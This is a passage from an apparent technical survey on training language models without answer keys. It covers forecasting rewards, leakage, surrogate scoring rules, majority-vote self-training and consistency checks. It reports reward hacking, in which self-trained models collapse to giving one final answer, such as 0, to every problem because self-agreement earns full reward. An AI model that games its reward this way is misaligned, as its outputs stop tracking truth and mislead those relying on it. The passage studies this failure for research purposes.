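How much training helps also depends on the evidence the model receives. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, with research gathered in advance and tools for building a probability distribution. Mantic reports that training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models it tested. On this scale, 0 corresponds to always answering 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. Without the research and tools, the gain was only 3 points, and the trained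 model never reached the score that the untrained model had with them.

None of the three 2026 experiments compares its trained model with people on the same test questions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found that general-purpose models had Brier scores that seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd but were significantly worse than those of expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a similar result on ForecastBench, a public benchmark, where as of October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. These scores can't be compared with those in the table, because some sets of questions are much easier than others.

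### Leakage and delay

The results only measure forecasting if the model had no access to the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that resolved questions may appear in the model's pretraining data. A news article with too early a date may also reveal the outcome, and so can the choice of questions. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and it resolved in March, the answer is almost certainly yes, so a collection of resolved questions contains too many that resolved early with a yes.

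For their Polymarket test set, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions originally due to close before they collected the data. They used another model to flag articles that revealed too much, and began the test period after the last training question had resolved. During training they showed the model each question only once, because with repeated passes it severely overfit to outcomes it had already seen. Leakage inflates a model's test results, but it does more damage in training, where it rewards the model for finding or remembering the answer instead of forecasting.

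Slow feedback limits which questions developers can use. They can score a one-year forecast only if the model's data ended at least a year ago, and by then they may have a newer model and need to wait again. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* therefore used only forecasts for 7 to 90 days ahead.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, avoided using past events by forecasting only a day ahead. Each evening, three small open models searched the web and made forecasts on 500 unresolved questions, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The following evening, the system retrieved the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the models. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days. But the system could not retrieve outcomes in time for about 36% of the questions, which the researchers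 discarded. The models could also look up betting odds, so some of the improvement may have come from finding and copying them.

Recorded outcomes can be wrong as well as late. *Future-as-Label* used another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to read later news and decide whether each event had happened. This model had information the forecaster lacked, which makes it a much better judge than a model rereading the same evidence, but its mistakes still become incorrect labels.

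### Questions that never resolve

Forecasting can serve as a general training signal only if what the model learns carries over to other kinds of question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 models on open-ended questions made from daily news. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the resulting model, reports that its better calibration carried over to SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test factual and scientific knowledge. The paper's conference abstract adds that training reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA. This is encouraging for the railway station example, since SimpleQA also asks for short facts that models often don't know.

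All three tests have answer keys, though, so it is less clear that the benefit extends to the other examples. Training on the news penalizes a forecaster's mistaken theory of interest rates when the bank announces its decision, but it never penalizes the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because no announcement will settle that question. At most, it may make the model more cautious in general. And because the researchers discard questions with no clear resolution, the model never earns a reward for rejecting a false premise.

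A forecast can be scored against a market price instead of the eventual outcome. The price is available immediately, and it is less noisy than a single outcome, which is always 0 or 1 even when the right forecast was 60%. If the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the price, the best forecast is the price itself, so the model learns to reproduce the market's estimate, including its mistakes. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* reports that training on Polymarket prices was more stable, but that the project switched to real outcomes because prices had their own limits and biases. Xu et al. describe the choice between prices and outcomes as a tradeoff between bias and variance.

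### Correcting the score for a noisy stand-in

Suppose a second model marks each claim as true (1) or false (0), and its marks replace the missing answers. It wrongly marks a true claim as false with probability e<sub>1</sub>, and a false claim as true with probability e<sub>0</sub>. If e<sub>1</sub> is 0.3 and e<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, a claim with an 80% chance of being true has only a 58% chance of being marked true (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1). An ordinary proper scoring rule would train the first model to state 58% confidence instead of 80%.

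Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this bias by changing the score. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the ordinary scores for confidence q when the claim is true and false. The surrogate scores R for a mark of 1 and a mark of 0 are

$$R(q,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

$$R(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0)-e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

The average surrogate score equals the ordinary score, whichever way the truth turns out. If the claim is true, the mark is 1 with probability 1 − e<sub>1</sub>, and if it is false, the mark is 1 with probability e<sub>0</sub>, so the two averages are

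$$(1-e_1)R(q,1)+e_1R(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0)-e_1e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\,S(q,1)=S(q,1)$$

$$e_0R(q,1)+(1-e_0)R(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_0)(1-e_1)-e_0e_1}{1-e_0-e_1}\,S(q,0)=S(q,0)$$

In each line the terms in the other score cancel, so the best confidence to state is the same as if the true answers were available.

For example, with the same error rates and a stated confidence of 0.8, the ordinary Brier penalty is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The surrogate penalty is (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.26 for a mark of 1, and (0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.74 for a mark of 0. If the claim is true, the average surrogate penalty is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, the same as the ordinary penalty. If it is false, the average is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64, which also matches the ordinary penalty.

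The correction makes individual scores noisier because it widens the gap between the two possible scores by a factor of 1/(1 − e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>), which is 1.7 in this example and 5 if both error rates are 0.4. When the error rates add up to 1, the marks carry no information about the truth and the formula is undefined.

### Estimating the error rates without answers

The formula needs e<sub>0</sub> and e<sub>1</sub>, and measuring them directly would require the missing answers. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often several reporters agree. They collect at least three reports on each of many claims, and turn each stated probability into a mark by a random draw, so that a report of 70% becomes a 1 seven times in ten. Let π be the unknown share of claims that are true. Then α, the share of single marks that are 1, β, the share of pairs in which both are 1, and γ, the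 share of triples in which all three are 1, satisfy

$$\alpha=\pi(1-e_1)+(1-\pi)e_0$$

$$\beta=\pi(1-e_1)^2+(1-\pi)e_0^2$$

$$\gamma=\pi(1-e_1)^3+(1-\pi)e_0^3$$

The three equations in three unknowns have two solutions. Suppose the observed shares are 0.46, 0.298 and 0.2062. These fit a world where 60% of claims are true and reporters mark 30% of true claims false and 10% of false claims true. They fit equally well if 40% of claims are true and the reporters are usually wrong, marking 90% of true claims false and 70% of false claims true. Choosing between the solutions therefore requires knowing whether more than half of the claims are true.

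Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets of human judgements about geopolitics, trivia and other subjects. On nine of them, people's surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with their true Brier scores. So the method can identify good forecasters without using any outcomes, at least among people.

This estimate rests on two assumptions that language models are likely to break. The first is that reporters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Different models learn from overlapping text, and Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them brought little benefit. If all reporters always give the same mark, α, β and γ are equal, and error rates of zero satisfy all three equations. Every reporter would then be rated perfectly accurate, however many of the marks were wrong.

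The other assumption is that the claims are similar enough for the same error rates to apply to all of them. This is plausible in Liu and colleagues' example of a few hundred questions about whether studies in one journal will replicate. It is less plausible for a mixture of railway dates, medical beliefs and trick questions, where the stand-in may have a low average error rate but be wrong on nearly every question about a popular misconception.

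### A stand-in that is always wrong

Suppose the stand-in always marks as true the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, while its average error rates are still 0.3 and 0.1. The surrogate penalty for this claim is then always R(q, 1), which falls steadily from 1.5 at 0% stated confidence to −0.5 at 100%. A model that can distinguish this question from those on which the stand-in is more reliable therefore gets the lowest possible penalty by stating complete confidence in the false claim.

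The correction even strengthens the incentive to be confident in the misconception. Moving from 0% to 100% confidence improves the score by 1 with the uncorrected Brier penalty and by 2 with the correction. The formula gives extra weight to a mark of 1 because the stand-in often misses true claims and rarely accepts false ones. This weighting is sensible on average but harmful for this misconception.

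If developers knew that the stand-in was always wrong about a class of claims, they could set both error rates to 1 for that class, and the formula would reverse every mark. But to know this, they would need correct answers for at least a sample of those claims, because they can't detect a misconception that reporters share by checking whether the reporters agree.

### Confidence scored against the model's own majority answer

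Developers can most easily replace a missing outcome with the model's own answers. They sample many answers to a question, treat the most frequent one as correct, and score each answer's stated confidence by whether the answer matches it. If an answer has probability m of matching the majority, a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for stating confidence m, whether or not the answer is true. A model that learns this perfectly states the probability that its answer matches its own majority answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true.

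Suppose the model dates the railway station to 1874 in half of its samples and to 1871, the correct year, in 30%, with the rest spread over other years. In a vote among 64 samples, 1874 wins more than 95% of the time. A model scored against that vote does best by stating over 95% confidence in 1874 and almost none in 1871. If each answer were scored against one other randomly chosen sample instead, the best reports would be 50% and 30%, which better reflect how much the samples disagree. These numbers may be useful when a model tends to repeat its answer more often on questions it gets right. They are still misleading on the knuckles question if 90% of the samples give the arthritis answer.

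Surrogate scoring can't fix this by treating the samples as separate reporters. The samples for any one question are drawn independently, but they all come from the same model with the same beliefs. If a model always repeats its answer, its samples agree perfectly, and solving the three equations can give an estimated error rate of zero.

The problem can grow during training if the same vote also rewards the answers, because the model can make its answers agree more without becoming more accurate. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared training on majority answers with training on true answers, using Qwen2.5-7B and the AIME 2024 problems. Agreement rose much faster with majority answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its ceiling. Training on majority answers raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for the model trained on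 the true answers to the same problems. Yang and colleagues didn't train the model to state its confidence. If they had, and had scored that confidence against the same vote, the highest-scoring confidence would have risen with agreement even though nearly four in five answers were still wrong.

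## Agreement among a model's own answers

The majority-vote reward that Yang and colleagues tested assumes that if a model solves the same problem many times, its wrong answers should vary more than its correct ones. This is because a calculation usually has only one correct result but can go wrong in many ways.

### How the majority-vote reward works

Two groups published nearly the same method in the spring of 2025. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, named it test-time reinforcement learning, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, named it self-rewarded training. Both use the model's most frequent answer in place of an answer key:

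1. The model writes a group of solutions to one question (64 in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, 32 in Shafayat and colleagues').
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the label for that question.
4. Each solution earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. An ordinary update, such as GRPO's, makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

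The labels come from the current model at every step, so they can improve or deteriorate as the model changes.

Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem 16 times and gets it right 12 times. Rewarding each solution that matches the most common answer gives the same rewards as an answer key would, because the most common answer is correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

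Suppose the model dates the railway station 16 times, answering 1874 eight times, the correct 1871 five times and other years three times. The label is 1874 because it is the most common answer. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so answers of 1874 get an advantage of +1 and all the others get −1. With an answer key, the correct answers would have got +1.48 and the others −0.67. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the model away from the correct date, and 1874 will probably win the next vote by a wider margin.

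A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong, though. In the railway example, the three other years were also wrong, so their reward of 0 was correct. On a hard problem, the answers may vary so much that the most common one is wrong and has only 3 votes out of 16, while 2 answers are right and the other 11 are wrong in different ways. Those 11 still correctly receive a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it an advantage of the method. Yang and colleagues instead see it as a cause of premature convergence, because the model is still learning to repeat an answer whether or not it is correct.

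*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes the effect on a single question as sharpening. Training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favored, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

### Gains without labels

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized for mathematics, the accuracy of single answers rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so a single answer after training was right more often than the majority answer had been before. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others.

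Shafayat and colleagues tested their models on problems that were not in the training set. When they trained on MATH or on past AIME problems, the majority-vote reward matched the best accuracy achieved with true labels, about double that of the starting model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compiled later results from the same project, which they read off a graph and give as approximate:

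| Model | Training problems | MATH-500 before | After majority-vote training | After training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 43% | 78.5% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Big-Math | 52.7% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 43.0% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | DAPO | 52% | 71% | 86.5% |

The largest gains come from Qwen models and are hard to interpret. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain may have little to do with majority voting. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that only a mathematics-specialized Qwen model benefited from majority voting, while general-purpose Qwen and Llama models failed under prolonged training.

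The gains also depend on the subject. Zuo and colleagues' six main models improved by 7 to 40 percentage points on MATH-500, but their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

### How self-training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult competition problems. The model improved for 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true labels. Its accuracy then fell sharply, just as its reward jumped and its outputs moved far from those of the starting model. It had begun to answer almost every question with an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer.

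This is a form of reward hacking. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. Getting every question right would not earn it more. Once all the samples for a question agree, their advantages are zero, so the vote provides no training signal to correct the answer.

Rahman and colleagues found a particularly clear case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged on 0 as its final answer to every problem. They print two solutions from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both solutions earned full reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* describes this shortcut,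 in which the reasoning stays much the same and only the final answer changes.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward of this kind they tried. The model's starting knowledge, rather than the details of the method, determined when the collapse came. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict, with little compute, how much a model would gain from training on true labels.

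Very small training sets seem less prone to collapse. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem. They conjecture that the model settles on an answer to each problem, and the updates stop, before it finds one answer that it can give to all 30. He et al. report that small sets prevented collapse even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

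Training on majority answers can make a model worse at some problems without causing a general collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems as a small Qwen model trained on AMC, another mathematics competition. The model learned to solve some problems that its majority answer had initially got wrong, but stopped solving others that its majority answer had initially got right. The paper attributes these losses to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

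### Why a vote can improve answers to other questions

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a theorem that a reward based on a vote among sampled answers carries no more information about correctness than the answers themselves. It can carry less, because the vote discards everything except the winning answer. If training affected each question separately, a wrong majority would therefore stay wrong.

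But Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majorities often change. They trained Qwen3-4B with the majority-vote reward on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training set. The starting model's majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134 problems. After 20 training steps, the majority was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), while drawing new samples without further training corrected only about 7% of wrong majorities. The majority became wrong on just 3 of the 68 problems where it was right at the start.

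Their explanation is that the problems in a batch share one update. Each training step used 256 problems with 16 solutions each and applied the sum of the changes from all the rewards to one set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own rewards, and the rest came from the other problems.

Wrong labels from a majority vote matter only if the errors they cause add up. The first batch contained 76 problems on which some solutions were right but the majority was wrong. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

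### When errors cancel and when they add up

To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes, G<sub>vote</sub>, with the update that true labels would have produced from the same solutions, G<sub>true</sub>. They split the first into two parts:

$$G_{vote}=(1-\delta)\,G_{true}+E_\perp$$

δ measures how much of the true update is missing from the update based on votes. It shortens the step without changing its direction, as a lower learning rate would. The vector E<sub>⊥</sub> is perpendicular to the true update, so it changes the step's direction. The misdirection, R, is the length of E<sub>⊥</sub> divided by the length of the true update.

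The size of R depends on how vectors add. If n vectors have typical length s and average alignment ρ, their sum has a squared length of ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An alignment of 0 means that they point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, and an alignment of 1 means that they all point the same way. Now take a batch of B questions of which a share ε have wrong majorities. Applying the rule to the εB errors and to the B true gradients gives

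$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where the subscript e refers to the errors and g to the true gradients.

Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and true gradients have the same typical length, and ρ<sub>g</sub> is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0), the misdirection is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560, and it continues to shrink as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the true gradients are (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0.02), the misdirection is 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.31 with 2,560, and it stays above 0.30 however large the batch. If ρ<sub>e</sub> is 0.3, the misdirection is 1.08 with 256 questions and rises towards 1.16 as the batch grows, so the part of the update that points elsewhere is longer than the whole true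 update.

This is why the share of wrong labels can matter less than what the errors have in common. The same applies to any attempt to average away mistakes, since averaging removes scattered errors but not shared ones.

### Measurements on five models

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues calculated both updates for five models on mathematics problems. Even with true labels, two batches of different problems produce somewhat different updates, so the vote update can't be expected to match the true-label update perfectly. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and measured how closely the two halves' true-label updates agreed, then how closely one half's vote update agreed with the other half's true-label update. They measured agreement by cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The last column gives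 an estimate of the cosine after removing the noise that comes from the choice of problems.

| Model | True labels vs true labels | Votes vs true labels | Corrected cosine, votes vs true labels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
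| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The corrected cosine is indistinguishable from 1 on all five models. The alignment of individual errors supports this result. For Qwen3-4B, the true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The vote's errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

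The comparison leaves out problems on which the solutions were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update there. A vote can still produce an update when all the solutions are wrong, by rewarding the most common false answer. When every problem was included for Qwen3-4B, the corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection in a batch of that size rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

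### Random and rule-based errors

The researchers then corrupted the true labels in two ways, using the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B each time. In one version, they reversed rewards at random. In the other, they reversed a similar share by a fixed rule, taking the reward from the longest correct solutions and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with true labels |
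|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random reversals | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random reversals | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Reversals by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random reversals do so little harm because they shorten the expected update without changing its direction. If each reward r has a probability ε of being reversed, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant ε and leaves the expected update at 1 − 2ε of its original length, or 40% when ε = 0.3. The length rule's errors, however, favor short solutions on every problem, so they add up, and at an error rate of about 30% the update points slightly away from the one that true labels would give.

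Rahman and colleagues' training runs suggest that the account is broadly right, but that how well it holds depends on the model. They replaced some of the true labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the label a wrong majority vote would produce. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% corrupted. Llama models got worse once 50% were corrupted, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. Llama fitted the false labels almost as fast as the true ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it was memorizing answers.

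### Why true labels still end ahead

Majority votes and true labels can update a model in the same direction at each step and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each signal on the same problems. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting.

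A larger batch didn't clearly close the gap, so misdirection within a step probably isn't the cause. The errors at different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true gradients. They accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would, but this may not explain the whole difference.

The runs were also too short to show what happens later. They lasted 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 when its accuracy peaked. The eventual collapse fits the theory. Once a model starts to favor the answer 0 on many questions, the vote makes the same error on all of them, and these errors add up. Wilson and colleagues didn't observe this transition, so it remains an inference.

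### Rewarding certainty directly

Some methods reward the model for confident next-token predictions instead of using a majority vote. One reward is the negative of the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has a probability of 99%, so more confident predictions receive a higher reward. Another reward is self-certainty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the model's prediction, which is large when the prediction is concentrated on a few tokens.

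These rewards need no program to extract and compare answers, so they work on open-ended text, but they are even less directly related to truth because any text predictable to the model earns a high reward. In the results Wilson and colleagues compiled, a self-certainty method called INTUITOR achieved 76% to 111% of the gain from true labels on school and competition mathematics. In Rahman and colleagues' longer runs, however, self-certainty training collapsed with every model and subject, including the mathematics-specialized model that had remained stable under majority voting.

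The gradient measurements suggest that this happens because a reward for certainty favors the same kind of response to every question, so its errors share a direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, INTUITOR's corrected cosine with true labels was only 0.54. Most of the difference came from a preference related to response length, and controlling for length raised the cosine to 0.96. On the two Llama models, controlling for length lowered the cosine from 0.86 and 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.76.

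### Safeguards against collapse

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their true labels, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled sample was enough to avoid the collapse. This is strong evidence for mathematics, but developers would need a labeled sample that resembles the questions they care about.

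Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking all the labels from the starting model, so that the model in training couldn't influence them. This made training more stable, with similar accuracy. But fixed labels seem to slow learning as well as collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (a correct majority on 33% of problems, against 35%), but delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

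A third approach is to train only on questions where the vote is decisive. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the third of DAPO where its initial answers agreed most. The model kept improving over three passes through these problems and performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies a similar idea during training, rewarding an answer only when it meets strict criteria for consensus and treating some other answers as negative examples. Both approaches suit mathematics, where agreement usually indicates that a problem is easy, but with popular misconceptions, selecting for agreement would keep the questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

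Yang and colleagues weight each vote by the model's internal confidence and reduce the updates from questions whose answers have become too uniform. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by about 2 points, to 53.8%, still far below the 78.7% they got with true labels.

Preparing the model beforehand may help more than adjusting the vote. Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, which were larger if the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not work. But the reasoning examples had verified answers, so this method still needs ground truth, at an earlier stage of training.

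### What happens to misconceptions

All of the gradient measurements concern mathematics. Wilson and colleagues predict that self-generated labels will fail where models share errors across many questions, as with widely held misconceptions, but they did not test this. Their experiments with rule-based reversals support part of the argument by showing that errors with a common direction can ruin an update. It is still unknown whether misconceptions produce such errors.

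Errors on different questions might add up. If a batch contains the question about cracking knuckles and others about broken mirrors, cold weather and sugar, the model's majority may give the popular belief each time. These beliefs have little factual content in common, but all the rewards would favor repeating what people usually say over what the evidence supports. The errors will add up if that tendency has its own direction in the model's parameters; otherwise, they could scatter as mistakes in algebra do. Measuring ρ<sub>e</sub> on a labeled set such as TruthfulQA could show which happens.

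Overall misdirection can be low even when training reinforces misconceptions, because the formula averages over the whole batch. If misconceptions make up 2% of the questions and have a ρ<sub>e</sub> of 0.3, with the other values as before, they cause a misdirection of only about 0.08 in a very large batch. The model would still improve on most questions, so its average accuracy could rise even as it became more likely to repeat misconceptions, such as that knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

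Mathematics problems share methods, so learning to solve one can correct a model's majority answer to another. But learning when one railway station opened gives almost no information about when another did, so training on the rest of the batch is unlikely to correct a wrong majority answer about a station. The small gains on GPQA, which relies more on specific knowledge, are consistent with this, though its questions may be too hard for these models to vote on reliably.

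For the interest-rate forecast, rewarding the majority answer destroys information that the model already has. If the model answers "lower" in 60% of its samples and "not lower" in 40%, those shares could be a reasonable forecast. The reward pushes the share of "lower" answers towards 100%, whatever the bank eventually does.

The question about rules for all artificial intelligences has no short answer to extract, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack a suitable way to compare answers for a vote. Some methods instead group answers with similar meanings. If most samples name the Three Laws of Robotics, those answers will form the largest group, and a sample that rejects the question's premise will receive a lower reward because it is in the minority.

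## Consistency across paraphrases and related questions

Consistency checks look for contradictions among a model's answers to separate questions. They can sometimes expose a mistake that the model makes every time, which repeated sampling of the same question would miss. For example, a model may always date a railway station to 1874 but, when asked about the town's history, say that trains were stopping at the station in 1872. The contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even if the right date is unknown.

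### What the checks require

Let F(P) be the probability that a model assigns to claim P. The most common checks are:

| Check | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 70% that the interest rate "will be lower", 55% that it "will have fallen" |
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 60% that the rate will be lower, 60% that it won't |
| Conjunction | F(P and Q) is no higher than F(P) or F(Q) | 30% that the rate will fall, 40% that it will fall and unemployment will rise |
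| Conditional probability | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 50% that the rate will fall, 50% that unemployment will rise if it does, 40% for both together |
| Irrelevant cue | The answer is the same with and without the cue | "No" when asked neutrally whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, "yes" after the user claims that it does |

The paraphrase and cue checks also work on ordinary answers without probabilities.

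Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that if a set of answers breaks a rule that the true answers must obey, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't identify which. If the answers obey the rule, they may all be right or all be wrong. A model passes every check in the table if it assigns 100% to the arthritis claim and 0% to its negation however the user words the question, whether or not the claim is true.

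The proof also depends on the rule being sound. Two wordings may differ slightly in meaning, and a user's opinion is irrelevant only if the user has no special knowledge. If the user is the archivist who just looked up the station's opening date, the model should change its answer.

### What inconsistency costs

The argument for consistency is stronger for probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to the claim that the interest rate will be lower and 0.6 to the claim that it won't, and treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay 1 if the claim is true. Someone could sell it both bets for 1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the model loses 0.20 either way.

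The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. One of the two claims is true and the other false, so assigning 0.6 to each gives a total penalty of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. Assigning 0.5 to each gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is lower whichever claim is true.

This works for a geometric reason. If the two probabilities are plotted as a point on a graph, the truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the consistent pairs form the straight line between those points. The summed Brier penalty is the squared distance from the model's point to the truth. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the point closer to both possible truths. By Pythagoras's theorem, this reduces the penalty by the squared length of the move, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

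If the probabilities assigned to a set of related claims break the rules of probability, some other probabilities obey the rules and score better however the facts turn out. No alternative scores better than a consistent set in every case. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved this for the squared penalty and any finite set of related claims. Predd and colleagues extended the result to other proper scoring rules in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), assuming that the total score is a sum of separate scores for each claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) weakens that assumption considerably.

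The theorem guarantees only that some consistent forecast is better. The model could also repair 0.6 and 0.6 by changing them to 0.6 and 0.4, which would give a summed penalty of 0.32 if the rate fell and 0.72 if it didn't. Only pairs within about one percentage point of 0.5 and 0.5 are certain to beat the original, but a reward for probabilities that sum to 1 would be the same for every consistent pair.

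The guaranteed reduction in penalty is also small compared with the penalty for a false belief. Suppose the arthritis claim is false. If the model assigns 0.9 to the claim and 0.3 to its negation, its summed penalty is 1.30. Moving to the nearest consistent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, reduces this only to 1.28. Assigning 1 to the claim and 0 to its negation is perfectly consistent but gives the maximum penalty of 2, while assigning 1 to both gives a penalty of only 1.

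### Tests on forecasters

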